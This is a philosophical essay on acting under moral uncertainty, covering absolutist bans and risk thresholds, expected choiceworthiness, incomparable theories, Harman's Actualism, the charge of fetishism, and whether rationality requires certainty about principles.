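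The philosopher Brian Weatherson makes a different distinction. *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, which argues against him, describes two of his examples. Carla is baking a cake with a powder that is probably sweetener but may be arsenic. Martha is about to eat a steak and thinks this is probably permissible but may be seriously wrong. Weatherson thinks that Carla takes an unjustified risk, but that Martha does nothing wrong unless eating meat really is wrong. Carla is in the hunter's position. Martha resembles the traveller, except that if she is mistaken, the animal has suffered a real wrong. A theologian who allowed the traveller his bird would therefore need a further argument to allow Martha her steak.

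The householder's problem is harder in another way, because she has no safe option. Correcting the parrot avoids a possible lie but may get her guest killed. Being told to take the safer side doesn't help her until she knows which side is safer. The reasoning about the hunter suggests protecting the guest, since a mistake about him would mean his death, while a mistake about the parrot might leave a murderer with a false belief.

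### Two skiers

If the hunter had to rule out every possibility of hitting a man, he could never shoot. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) argues that someone who accepts an absolute ban on killing the innocent has no good way to say how small the chance of killing an innocent person must be for an act to be permissible. Moral philosophers can easily overlook this problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* observes, they tend to argue about cases like the runaway trolley, in which everyone knows who will die.

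Jackson and Smith used "absolute ban" to mean a ban that depends on what kind of act something is, regardless of the alternatives. Without that condition, even utilitarianism would be absolutist, since it always forbids doing less good than one could.

In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. The agent's moral theory requires her to shoot him if he is doing this deliberately and absolutely forbids it if he is unaware of the danger. She is certain of the theory but can't tell which kind of skier he is. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that many absolutists would let her shoot him either way, and he prefers the example of punishing people for crimes they did not commit. This example raises the same difficulty, because any court that convicts people at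 all will sometimes convict the innocent.

If she applied the ban whenever there was any chance that the skier was innocent, she could never shoot anyone, because there is always some chance. The same rule for promises would leave her hardly able to act, since almost anything she does might break a promise she has forgotten. If she instead applied the ban only when she was certain that he was innocent, it would almost never apply.

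The remaining possibility is a threshold. Suppose she must not shoot if the chance of innocence is above 5%, and otherwise she should save the ten people. Two skiers now come down different paths, each threatening a different group of ten, and each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent. She ought to shoot the first skier, and she ought to shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

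1 − 0.96² = 0.0784

or 7.84%, so she ought not to shoot both.

A smaller risk only delays the conflict. If each skier had a 0.1% chance of being innocent, the chance that at least one was innocent would pass 5% with the fifty-second skier.

Two acts can be permissible separately but wrong together. In Huemer's example, a bomb-disposal officer can make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but cutting both will set it off, because cutting one changes what cutting the other will do. Huemer's principle excludes such cases. It states that if one may do each of two acts whether or not one does the other, then one may do both. Shooting the first skier has no effect on whether the second is innocent, so the threshold seems to violate this principle.

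One way to avoid this problem would be to make the ban depend on something the agent can be certain of, such as her own intentions. Huemer considers an absolute ban on *intentionally* harming the innocent, which would let a pilot bomb a military target if he foresaw but did not intend civilian deaths. But people can be wrong about their intentions. More importantly, the agent certainly intends to shoot the skier, so she still has to ask how likely he is to be innocent. The ban could instead cover only those who specifically intend that their victims be innocent, but then it would not apply to a pilot who bombed a city to terrify the enemy and didn't care whether the inhabitants were innocent.

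### Counting each person's risk separately

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, replied that the threshold works if the ban rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to the 4% chance that he himself is innocent. Neither faces the combined risk of 7.84%, so neither can object to it, and the agent may shoot both.

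This gives up the idea that the agent must avoid killing an innocent person, whoever it turns out to be. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, adds that absolutists who take this approach can't allow groups to have rights of their own, and that the conflict comes back when several risks fall on one person. Suppose a doctor gives a patient three treatments, each with an independent 4% chance of harming her. The chance that at least one harms her is about 11.5%, so the doctor may give each treatment but not all three. Huemer concedes that such cases are rarer, so this is some progress.

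Huemer's more serious objection involves a soldier in a just war who can end it in two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. If the threshold is 10% for each individual, he may not shoot the brother, but he may launch the missile because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%. A defender could add a ban on acts that are certain to kill *somebody* innocent. That seems right, but the ban would not rest only on the risk that each individual can object to.

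### Ruling out the combination

Hawley (2008), in *Moral Absolutism Defended*, kept the threshold for combined acts. According to Lee-Stronach, Hawley's rule is that the agent first eliminates every option that is too likely to break the ban, then chooses the best of the rest, perhaps by maximising expected utility. In the case of the two skiers, she eliminates shooting both. That leaves shooting one or neither, and she should shoot one and let the other group of ten die.

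The rule gives a consistent answer, but whether she ought to shoot one skier now depends on what she does about the other. Ten people die whom she would have saved if theirs had been the only avalanche. The answer also depends on which acts she has to consider together. Huemer applies this kind of reasoning to juries. Someone who has already helped to convict a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence has used up most of a 5% limit on the total risk of convicting an innocent person. In the next trial she would need to be about 99% sure of guilt, while a first-time juror could convict at 95%. If she also had to count the risks that other juries had taken, the courts would soon be unable to convict anybody.

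Lee-Stronach argues that the first step can eliminate every option. A doctor has thirty patients, each with a 90% chance of responding well only to one drug and a 10% chance of responding well only to another. Either drug harms a patient who needs the other one. Giving everyone the first drug is obviously best, but the chance of harming at least one patient is about 96%. If the threshold is 95%, the rule eliminates this option and every other way of treating them all, since the others are even more likely to harm someone. This objection depends on the stipulation that the doctor must treat them. The agent on the mountain can always refrain from shooting, so the rule leaves her at least one option, though it may be a terrible one.

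### Giving up the absolute ban

Huemer concludes that the simplest solution is to give the ban a large but finite weight. If certainly killing an innocent person has weight *W*, then a probability *p* of doing so has weight *p* × *W*. If *W* is 100 lives, a 4% chance that the skier is innocent counts as much as four lives, which is less than the ten she can save, so she should shoot. With two skiers, both sides of the comparison double, to eight lives and twenty, so she should shoot both and there is no conflict.

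Around 1900, a few Catholic theologians proposed a somewhat similar doctrine called *compensationism*, which took account of how important the law was and how much good the doubtful act would do, as well as how probable the opinions were. It won little support. Philosophers who weigh whole moral theories against each other often use expected values too.

Huemer's solution requires giving up absolutism. If *W* is 100 lives, one should kill a person who is certainly innocent to save 101 others. Huemer accepts this sort of consequence and doubts that absolutists have evidence that the weight is infinite rather than very large. Ross could accept the solution without giving up anything, because he allowed any duty to be outweighed.

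Lee-Stronach tries to use expected values without giving up the ban. *Morality, Uncertainty*, a later article, proves that a theory that judges each risky act only by its own features can't avoid the conflict between single acts and combinations. But a theory can compare the available options and limit how much good consequences count when they compete with a wrong. Suppose killing an innocent person counts 100 against an act, and the value of saving lives can approach but never reach 5. Then the agent must never kill someone who is certainly innocent, however many lives that would save.

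A 4% chance of killing an innocent person now counts 4 against shooting. If saving ten people is worth 4.5, she should shoot a lone skier. If saving twenty is worth 4.8, she should not shoot two, because the two risks together count 8 against it. Her best option is then to shoot only one, as Hawley said. But on these numbers, saving the first ten people is worth 4.5 and saving the second ten adds only 0.3. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that it is hard to see why helping someone should matter less because others are helped too, and suggests that the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong to achieve it.

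### A threshold nobody has to choose

The 5% figure was arbitrary, and absolutists need a reason to put the threshold in one place instead of another. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives a threshold from the principle of *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. Tarsney argues that nobody could have a good reason to choose a dominated option.

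In his example, a man has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. Keeping a binding promise has infinite positive value for him, and breaking one has infinite negative value. If there is no binding promise, going to the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. The table shows the possible outcomes.

| | Binding promise | No binding promise |
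|---|---|---|
| Paint the house | +∞ | +5 |
| Go to the game | −∞ | +20 |

Suppose the chance of a binding promise is 0.5. Painting is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 0.5 chance of that. Both have a 0.5 chance of being worth at least 20, but only painting can have infinite value, so painting dominates. If the chance of a binding promise is 0.49, the game has a 0.51 chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 0.49 chance, so dominance no longer requires him to paint. The threshold of 0.5 follows from the value of promises and the rule about dominance.

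In one version of Tarsney's story, the man can't remember whether he made the promise. In the other, he knows he agreed by text message while in hospital on strong painkillers, but doesn't know whether such a promise binds. The first is a doubt of fact and the second a doubt of law, but the calculation is the same. Tarsney notes that absolutists must be at least as strict as probabiliorists in such cases. A probabilist could go to the game if he had solid support for the view that promises made while drugged don't bind, even if the opposite view were more probable.

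The result sets only a minimum standard. A judge who thinks there is a 49% chance the defendant is innocent clearly should not convict, but dominance alone doesn't forbid convicting. Tarsney allows for stricter principles, and admits that absolutists will find it hard to explain why some bans should be stricter than others without moving towards a view like Huemer's.

Combinations of acts are still a problem. If each skier has a 30% chance of being innocent, each shot falls below the threshold, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 51%. Tarsney suggests judging each choice separately, so that she may shoot both. Following Jackson and Smith, he then supposes that she could kill both with one bullet. He counts this as two choices made with one movement, but only if she could also have shot the skiers separately. If she can only shoot both or neither, she has one choice and may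 not shoot. Tarsney calls this extremely counterintuitive, but he thinks every absolutist must accept something at least as bad.

Tarsney supports this with a series of cases. Most people would allow someone to run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. It then seems permissible for a thousand people to do this independently, for one person to do it a thousand times, or for one person to press a thousand buttons at once, each with the same risk and benefit. Replacing those buttons with a single master button doesn't seem to make a moral difference. But pressing the master button is about 99.996% likely to kill at least one innocent person, and would kill ten on average. If that is permissible, it seems permissible to press a button that will certainly kill exactly ten innocent people and save 10,000. An absolutist has to reject one of these steps, and Tarsney thinks the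 least bad one to reject is the step where the master button becomes the only one available.

### Where the threshold belongs

The agent on the mountain can be certain that killing the innocent is wrong and that each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, yet still be unsure whether she may shoot a lone skier. Suppose she may shoot only if the chance of innocence is below some threshold, and she has credence 0.5 that the threshold is 5% and credence 0.5 that it is 1%. Her credence that she may shoot is then 0.5. Whether she is unsure of her principle or only of how to apply it depends on whether the threshold is part of the principle.

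If the threshold were the same for every ban, it would be natural to treat it as a separate principle about application. In *Deontological Decision Theory*, Barrington (2022) discusses decision rules that ignore all small enough probabilities and explains that absolutist theories can give enough guidance about risk if people follow such a rule. The maxim "A doubtful law does not bind" was also meant for laws in general. Someone could adopt or reject either rule without changing her mind about killing.

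But a single threshold doesn't seem to suit every ban. A 10% chance of breaking a promise to paint a house matters little, while a 10% chance that the shape in the bushes is a man is a very good reason not to shoot. If the acceptable risk depends on how bad the wrong is, the threshold partly reflects how much the principle matters. It then seems to belong with the agent's principles, as other general truths about weight do.

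Two judges might both say that punishing the innocent is absolutely wrong, yet one convicts when guilt is at least 95% likely and the other only when it is at least 99.9% likely. Given 1,000 defendants who are each 98% likely to be guilty, the first judge will convict them all and punish about 20 innocent people, while the second will convict nobody. The judges agree about what makes a punishment wrong but disagree about a general standard for punishing people, and learning more about any of the defendants would not settle this.

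The agent can doubt the threshold even if it is called a separate principle. The theologians tried to solve this by requiring the reflex principle to be certain, but they could not agree on which one was certain. A probabilist could argue that, since it is doubtful whether people must follow the more probable opinion and a doubtful law does not bind, they are free to follow the less probable one. This would persuade only someone who already accepted that a doubtful law does not bind, which the probabiliorists disputed in such cases.

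## Whether moral uncertainty is a doubt about application

The theologians wanted a person in doubt to act on at least one principle that she was certain of. Someone who divides her credence between whole moral theories may seem to have no such principle. A defender of the application view can reply that she is still certain that she should do what is right, or that she should weigh the theories in a particular way, and that when she wavers between Kantianism and utilitarianism, she is only unsure what this higher principle requires. If that reply works, every moral doubt is a doubt about application.

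### Expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues defend a rule for people who waver in this way. They call the strength of the reasons for choosing an option its *choiceworthiness*, and different theories can assign different amounts of it to the same option. Let *P*(*T*₁) be the agent's credence in theory *T*₁, and let CW₁(*A*) be the choiceworthiness of option *A* if *T*₁ is true. With *n* theories, the *expected choiceworthiness* of *A* is

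EC(*A*) = *P*(*T*₁) × CW₁(*A*) + *P*(*T*₂) × CW₂(*A*) + … + *P*(*Tₙ*) × CWₙ(*A*)

The agent should choose the option with the highest total. This is the usual rule for choosing when the facts are uncertain, with moral theories in place of states of the world.

In one of their examples, a doctor called Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole vial, she will survive with a disability, at a welfare of 50 on a scale where full health is 100. If Charlotte gets it all, she will recover completely. If Susan splits it, both will survive at 49. Susan is certain that she should add up welfare, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

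| | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Susan should split the drug. MacAskill and colleagues compare her to a doctor who can't tell which of two illnesses a patient has. Each of two drugs would cure one illness but kill a patient who had the other, and a third drug would almost completely cure either. The doctor would be reckless not to give the third drug, and they think Susan would be reckless in the same way if she didn't split hers.

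### Certain of something higher

Suppose Susan's higher principle is "do what is right". MacAskill and colleagues count an option as right only if no other option is more choiceworthy. Splitting the drug is second best on both of her views about chimpanzees, so she is certain that it isn't right. This principle alone would let her rule out only splitting, which is the option she should choose. MacAskill and colleagues infer that "ought" has two senses here. When Susan concludes that she ought to split the drug, she has no reason to give up either view, though splitting is slightly wrong on both.

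"Do what is right" has the same fault as "do not lie unless the lie is justified". A Kantian and a utilitarian can both be certain of it without agreeing on what makes an act right.

"Maximise expected choiceworthiness" gives Susan better guidance, but her moral uncertainty is no longer a doubt about how the principle applies. The rule takes her credences as inputs, so if she knows what they are and can do the sum, she knows exactly what it requires. She is still unsure what a chimpanzee's welfare is worth. Similarly, a gambler may be certain that he should maximise his expected winnings and certain which bet does so, without knowing which horse will win.

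Susan is unsure how much a whole kind of welfare counts, which is a general question about weight. If such questions belong to an agent's principles, as they seemed to in Ross's case, then she is unsure of a principle and has a further rule for handling that uncertainty. She might doubt that rule too, and so need another to handle that doubt.

### A fixed function of an unknown world

A better form of the redescription comes from writing about AI. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes according to how much an agent values them. The wiki entry *Moral uncertainty*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes an AI that is uncertain which utility function is correct. The AI has a single *meta-utility function*, which gives an outcome different values depending on what the world is like.

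In their example, eating cake is worth €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and €10 if he didn't. The agent therefore has a reason to study political history, although it will never be absolutely sure whether Oswald did it. It has no doubt about the meta-utility function, so it is in exactly the situation the application view describes, where the principle is fixed and an input is unknown.

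Yudkowsky and colleagues add a condition. For this to work as uncertainty, some conceivable observation must be able to resolve it. Suppose the correct function is *U*₁ if a fair quantum coin landed heads and *U*₂ if it landed tails, but the coin was flipped inside a sealed box that explosives then destroyed. An agent that thinks it can never find out how the coin landed will, Yudkowsky and colleagues point out, behave as if it were certain of one function:

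*U* = 0.5 × *U*₁ + 0.5 × *U*₂

Suppose a cake costs €8.50 and the coin decides whether it is worth €8 or €10. The agent values the cake at €9, buys it, and gains 50 cents on average. The agent would pay nothing for an investigation. Now suppose the value depends on Oswald instead, at the same even odds, and a historian can settle the matter. If the agent asks first, it will buy the cake only when the cake is worth €10, so it has an even chance of gaining €1.50, or 75 cents on average. This is 25 cents more than it gains by buying without asking, so the historian's answer is worth up to 25 cents.

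Susan's case works the same way. If she can't learn more about what chimpanzees are worth, she will act exactly like a doctor who is certain that a chimpanzee's welfare counts half as much as a human's. For that doctor, splitting the drug is worth 49 + 24.5 = 73.5 and each of the other options is worth 50, so both doctors will split it.

One could tell them apart by offering them evidence. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that Susan can pay $5 for a letter from her future self explaining what she concluded after thinking about animals for a long time. They think she clearly ought to buy it. The doctor who is certain of the half weight has no use for such a letter.

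The letter's value depends on how reliable it is. If it were sure to be correct, Susan could give the whole drug to the right patient and expect 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 75, which is only 1.5 more than she gets by splitting it. If the letter has a 90% chance of being correct, it is worth nothing, because she would split the drug whichever answer it gave. After reading that chimpanzees count fully, she would expect 90 from giving Charlotte the whole drug and 93.1 from splitting it. After reading that they count for nothing, she would expect 50 from giving Anne the whole drug and 53.9 from splitting it. Only a letter that moved her credence in chimpanzees' full value above about 96%, or below about 2%, could change what she does. If she could not split the drug, the same letter would be well worth reading.

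The letter is a bigger problem for "do what is right". If chimpanzees count for nothing, buying the letter and treating Anne is worse than just treating Anne, because it wastes $5. If they count fully, buying the letter and treating Charlotte is worse than just treating Charlotte. So buying the letter is not right on either view, even when the letter would be decisive.

But it isn't clear that Susan has a meta-utility function. Oswald shot Kennedy in some possible worlds and not in others. MacAskill and colleagues take fundamental moral truths to be necessary, and if they are, a chimpanzee's welfare can't count in one world and not in another that is the same in every non-moral way. Susan's function would then have no fact about the world to depend on, whereas the value of the cake depends on whether Oswald shot Kennedy.

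She could adopt the principle of giving chimpanzees whatever weight she would give them after ten years of careful reflection. What weight she would give them is a fact about her psychology, so her doubt would be factual. But she would have to be certain that her reflection settles the matter, and she might reasonably doubt that, since people's moral judgment sometimes gets worse over ten years of reflection. She could instead use Hacking's personally possible worlds, which allow for things that an agent hasn't yet reasoned out. Her doubt would then be about derivation, but she would need a principle from which the value of a chimpanzee's welfare follows, and she doesn't have one yet.

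### Theories without a common scale

Susan's two views share a unit because both measure Anne's welfare in the same way, but most moral theories have no unit in common. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to give her money away. On an impartial theory, giving it to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and giving it to her family is worth 10. On a theory of special obligations, the charity is worth 40 and the family 60. Her credence is 0.4 in the impartial theory and 0.6 in the theory of special obligations, so the expected choiceworthiness of giving to the charity is 400 + 24 = 424 and of giving to her family is 4 + 36 = 40.

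However, moral theories usually fix at most an *interval scale*, like the scales for temperature. They determine how one difference in value compares with another but not the size of the unit. Dividing all the impartial theory's numbers by 100 therefore leaves the theory unchanged. But the charity now gets 4 + 24 = 28 and the family gets 0.04 + 36 = 36.04, so the winner should give the money to her family. Neither theory determines which numbers she should use.

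Even if she could justify the original numbers, a theory she hardly believes might determine her choice. If her credence in the impartial theory were only 0.02, the charity would still score higher, by 59.2 to 59. Makins calls this *swamping*. Defenders of the rule reply that it is meant to be sensitive to high stakes, and Makins agrees that swamping and this sensitivity are two aspects of the same feature.

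Some theories don't even provide an interval scale. They may only rank options or, like the Ten Commandments, list what one must and mustn't do. MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating theories that only rank options like voters in an election, each with as many votes as the agent's credence in it. They favour a version of the *Borda count*, in which a voter gives an option one point for each option ranked below it. Suppose that Susan's two views were only rankings. One puts Anne first, splitting second and Charlotte third, and the other reverses the order. Anne and Charlotte each get 2 points from one view and none from the other, while splitting gets 1 from each, so at even credences all three options tie. Susan no longer has a reason to prefer splitting the drug, because that reason depended on how close splitting came to the best option on each view.

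So the redescribed agent isn't certain of a single higher principle, because she needs one rule for theories with a shared unit, another (the Borda count) for theories that only rank options, and others for mixtures. MacAskill and colleagues call this approach "divide and conquer". It is sensible, but few people who are torn between Kant and utilitarianism could truthfully say they were already certain of the Borda count.

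Someone who is unsure which moral view is right can sometimes choose without comparing the views on a common scale. MacAskill and colleagues describe Jane, who is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy just as much. Jane thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter, but it might. She should order the risotto, because it is at least as good on both views and better on one. But if she also gives some credence to a view on which the foie gras is better, perhaps because it would please her host, this reasoning no longer applies.

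Makins's remedy is for the lottery winner to ask how much she would want each option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. Her answers are all her own desires, so they are on one scale. Suppose she would prefer giving to the charity by 12 units if the impartial theory were true, and giving to her family by 20 if the other theory were true. Weighted by her credences in the two theories, these preferences come to 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 for the charity and 0.6 × 20 = 12 for her family, so she should choose her family. The method also works for the Ten Commandments, because she can want to keep a commandment without deciding how much value the Commandments assign to keeping it.

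Makins's account is the most natural way to rescue the redescription of moral uncertainty as doubt about application, because the agent's desires work like a meta-utility function. But the fixed element is how much she wants things, including things that have nothing to do with morality. Makins intends it as an account of what it is *rational* to do, one that balances moral commitment against self-interest. A lottery winner who would keep the money even supposing that morality required her to give it away could follow the method perfectly. She would be certain of her preferences, but that would not make her certain of a moral principle.

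Jennifer Rose Carr proposed in 2020 to handle moral uncertainty without moral theories. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi 2022) explains that Carr's agent divides her credence among narrower moral hypotheses and maximises expected value over those. The householder might be unsure whether lying to the pursuer is as bad as breaking a man's finger or as bad as breaking his arm. She can average the two without working out what Kant's theory implies about other cases.

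Aboodi objects that the problem of justifying comparisons between values is not specific to theories. The householder's average assumes that a broken arm is equally bad on both hypotheses. That assumption needs justification, because it would be wrong if she came to think honesty more important because she had come to think bodily injury less important. Aboodi also argues that people can use Carr's method despite this problem.

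Carr's proposal suits the application view better than the standard account does, because it describes people who are unsure how much a given consideration counts, as in most moral doubt. But, as with Ross's duties, only a doubt about how much a particular lie counts could be a doubt about application.

### Doubting a theory and doubting a calculation

The distinction can also affect how a decision is calculated. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a firefighting robot in a burning hospital. It can save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient. It has little time and computing power, so its forecast of how many people the insulin would save is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil argue that a robot should have less credence in utilitarianism when it can't calculate consequences well, and that the adjustment can differ between options.

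In one version, the robot divides its credence between act utilitarianism, under which it would always calculate utility directly, and a two-level theory, under which it would normally follow rules.

| | Left room: credence | Left room: value | Right room: credence | Right room: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
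| *Expected choiceworthiness* | | *2.2* | | *2.61* |

The room on the left is better according to both theories, but the robot chooses the room on the right. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a wide class of methods. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that it isn't necessarily a fault.

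It looks more like a fault if doubts about application are separate from doubts about principles. The robot's shaky forecast is a reason to be unsure what utilitarianism requires, not evidence against utilitarianism. The robot could represent this uncertainty by keeping the same credences for both rooms and averaging the value of saving the insulin over the possible forecasts. If the left room were still better on both theories, it would have the higher expected choiceworthiness, whatever the credences were. If the average were low enough, act utilitarianism would favour the right room, and the theories would no longer agree. Either way, the robot would never reject an option that was better on every theory it took seriously.

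### Whether moral doubt excuses

On the standard account, it makes little practical difference whether a doubt is factual or moral, since both go into the same sum. For the Excluders it makes all the difference. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Elizabeth Harman starts from a case of factual error. Anne, a wife rather than Susan's patient, gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is the cure for his illness, and it turns out to be poison. She isn't to blame for poisoning him, because she did what she should have done given her beliefs. Uncertaintists would treat moral doubts in the same way, and Harman argues against them like this:

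1. If Uncertaintism is true, someone in the grip of a false moral view who acts as it requires does what she should do, given her beliefs.
2. A person who does what she should do, given her beliefs, is not to blame for it.
3. But people in the grip of false moral views are often to blame for what they do.
4. Therefore, Uncertaintism is false.

Her alternative is *Actualism*, the view that what a person should do, given their state of mind, usually depends on their non-moral beliefs and on what morality actually requires, whatever they think it requires.

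Two of Harman's examples have the same probabilities. Barbara, a police officer, has promised to practise her shooting. She is 90% sure the range is empty, but there may be a cleaner behind the targets. She obviously should not shoot. Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to a speaker who says that it is gravely wrong to teach women to drive, he is 10% sure that the speaker is right. If the wrong would be grave enough, maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires him to break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach Sue to drive, and that Sue may justly resent him if he refuses.

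Harman is right about Bob, but we can explain why without accepting Actualism. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether their rule should use the credences a person has or the ones she ought to have. A few speeches from which Bob learns nothing new about women are poor grounds for a credence of 10%, and with a more reasonable credence he might have no reason to refuse. This explanation doesn't cover someone whose false view is a reasonable response to misleading arguments. Harman would still blame some of those people, but others would not.

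Another reply is that being rational differs from being blameless. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish between judging how well a person's choices fit her moral beliefs and judging whether she cares about what actually matters. Huckleberry Finn, who helps a friend escape from slavery out of compassion although he believes that helping him is wrong, does badly by the first standard but well by the second. Bob may do the reverse if he refuses to teach Sue. In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) defends hedging on similar grounds, because he thinks the requirements of rationality come from an agent's beliefs about how worthwhile her options are.

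Harman anticipates this sort of answer. She says Uncertaintists are making a moral claim, because they would also tell a man who cared nothing about morality to be cautious. MacAskill and colleagues can still reply that such a man does what a conscientious person with his credences would not do, and that this is one way of falling short morally.

Susan's case counts against Actualism about as strongly as Bob's supports it. MacAskill and colleagues stipulate that chimpanzee welfare counts fully. An Actualist then has to say that Susan should give the whole drug to Charlotte and let Anne die, though Susan has no way of knowing this and could save both. Few people would blame her for splitting the drug. The difference from Bob's case seems to be that her doubt is reasonable.

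Redescribing a moral doubt as a doubt about application can't settle this dispute. Bob could say that he is certain he must treat his daughter rightly and is unsure only how that principle applies to driving lessons. The new description changes nothing about him, so he should be no more excused than before. Actualism also supports the application view less than it first appears to. Suppose a householder is certain that lying is wrong but unsure whether laying the table for one is a lie in the sense that matters. She knows all the relevant facts, so her doubt seems to be moral by Harman's standard, and her certainty about the principle doesn't entitle her to hedge.

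### The charge of fetishism

Brian Weatherson also denies that moral doubt works like factual doubt, but for a different reason. Carla stops baking because she may be using arsenic and somebody could die. If Martha puts down her steak only because eating it might be wrong, she seems to care about wrongness rather than about cattle. Weatherson took this idea from Michael Smith. On Smith's view, good people care about helping the needy and keeping promises, and someone who cares only about doing the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, has made a fetish of it.

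The charge is most damaging to the redescription argument. If an agent is certain of nothing except "do what is right", her one fixed concern is doing what is right, and everything else she cares about depends on what she concludes is right. A mother like that would look after her children because she had concluded that it was right, and would stop if she concluded otherwise.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that people can care both about doing right and about others for their own sake. Someone who looks after her children only because it is right lacks something, but so does someone who doesn't mind whether her acts are wrong. If Martha becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong, she should begin to care about cattle for their own sake. A concern with doing right could prompt that change in somebody who had never thought about cattle.

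They also describe a choice in which the agent has nothing else to care about. She can press either of two buttons and knows nothing about what they do, except that on one moral view both are right and on another the second is wrong. She should press the first. The case shows that it makes sense to ask what to do when in moral doubt, but real choices are hardly ever like this, and Weatherson could accept the case as a curiosity.

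He himself goes further, conceding that a person may properly refrain from an act because it might be cowardly or might violate the Golden Rule. Like "cruel" and "betray", "cowardly" describes an act, so someone who avoids cowardice isn't merely avoiding wrongness. People may therefore hedge over many doubts about how to classify an act. The householder may decide against staying silent because silence might betray her guest, and the charge of fetishism wouldn't apply to her.

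MacAskill and colleagues argue that Weatherson must concede more than this. Suppose a man is unsure which of two accounts of the virtues is correct. Both count compassion as a virtue, but one counts machismo as a virtue and the other as a vice. He can do something compassionate or something macho. Weatherson's concession lets the man choose the compassionate act, because the macho one might express a vice. But the man knows that the act is macho and doubts whether machismo is good, which is a doubt about a principle.

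### The crab

The doubts that these philosophers separate can be hard to tell apart in practice. In Aboodi's example, whether fish feel pain and how intense it can be are empirical questions, while whether their suffering is as bad as ours is a moral one. Suppose three cooks are each about to boil a live crab. They can stun it first, which takes 1 unit of trouble. Each cook has a credence of 0.1 that boiling the crab alive would wrong it, and if it would, the wrong would be 20 units bad.

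| Cook | Certain that | Has credence 0.1 that |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | Pain is bad in any animal | Crabs feel anything at all |
| Ben | Pain is bad in any animal, and a crab's nerves react to heat in a certain way | That reaction is pain, in the sense in which pain is bad |
| Cleo | Crabs feel pain | A crab's pain matters morally |

Ada has a doubt of fact, Ben one of classification and Cleo one of principle. By the standard account they should all stun the crab, because 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is more than 1. Harman would agree about Ada, who is in the same position as Barbara at the shooting range. But she would say that Cleo should stun the crab if its pain matters and need not if it doesn't, whatever Cleo's credence. Ben's case depends on how we understand his doubt. If he suspects that there is a fact about what it is like to be a crab, which no study of its nerves would reveal, he is like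 Ada. If he thinks he has all the facts and is deciding how broadly to apply the word "pain", he is closer to Cleo.

Suppose a fourth cook has both Ada's doubt and Cleo's, and the two doubts are independent. The chance that he would wrong the crab by boiling it alive is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and 0.01 × 20 is only 0.2, so the standard account allows him to do it. If a crab's pain does matter, Harman would say that he should stun it, since there is a 10% chance that it can feel the heat. Hedging usually makes people more careful, but here his moral doubt lets him be less careful than Ada, which is the kind of excuse Harman objects to.

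Cleo might redescribe her view by saying that she is certain that pain is bad in any creature with moral status, and unsure only whether a crab has moral status. Her doubt would then look like Ben's, or even Ada's, as though examining the crab could settle it. But the three cooks would learn from different things. A biologist with good evidence that crabs feel pain could raise Ada's credence from 0.1 to 0.9. The same evidence would leave Cleo just as unsure whether a crab has moral status, because she was already certain that crabs feel pain.

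## Whether rationality requires certainty about principles

Only thinking could settle Cleo's doubt about whether a crab's pain matters, which suggests an argument that her doubt is a failing. A perfect thinker would already have done that thinking and would be certain one way or the other. If a rational agent must be a perfect thinker, the application view is right that rationality requires certainty about principles.

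### What an ideal reasoner would know

In full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People can discover basic moral truths by reflection alone.
2. An ideal reasoner has finished reflecting, so she is certain of everything that reflection can establish.
3. On such questions, a rational agent's credences should match an ideal reasoner's.
4. Therefore, a rational agent is certain of the basic moral truths.

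Ross would have accepted the first premise, and mathematics seems to support the second. But mathematics also shows what is wrong with the third. In 1742 Leonhard Euler wrote to Christian Goldbach that he was completely certain that every even number is the sum of two primes, though he could not prove it. He later conjectured that nobody could make a fifth power by adding fewer than five others. In 1966 two mathematicians with a computer found that

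27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

An ideal reasoner would always have been certain that the conjecture was false. If Euler had tried to match her by becoming certain of his conjecture, he would have been certain of a falsehood. Under the third premise, limited reasoners should be certain of whatever is true, which doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know what that is.

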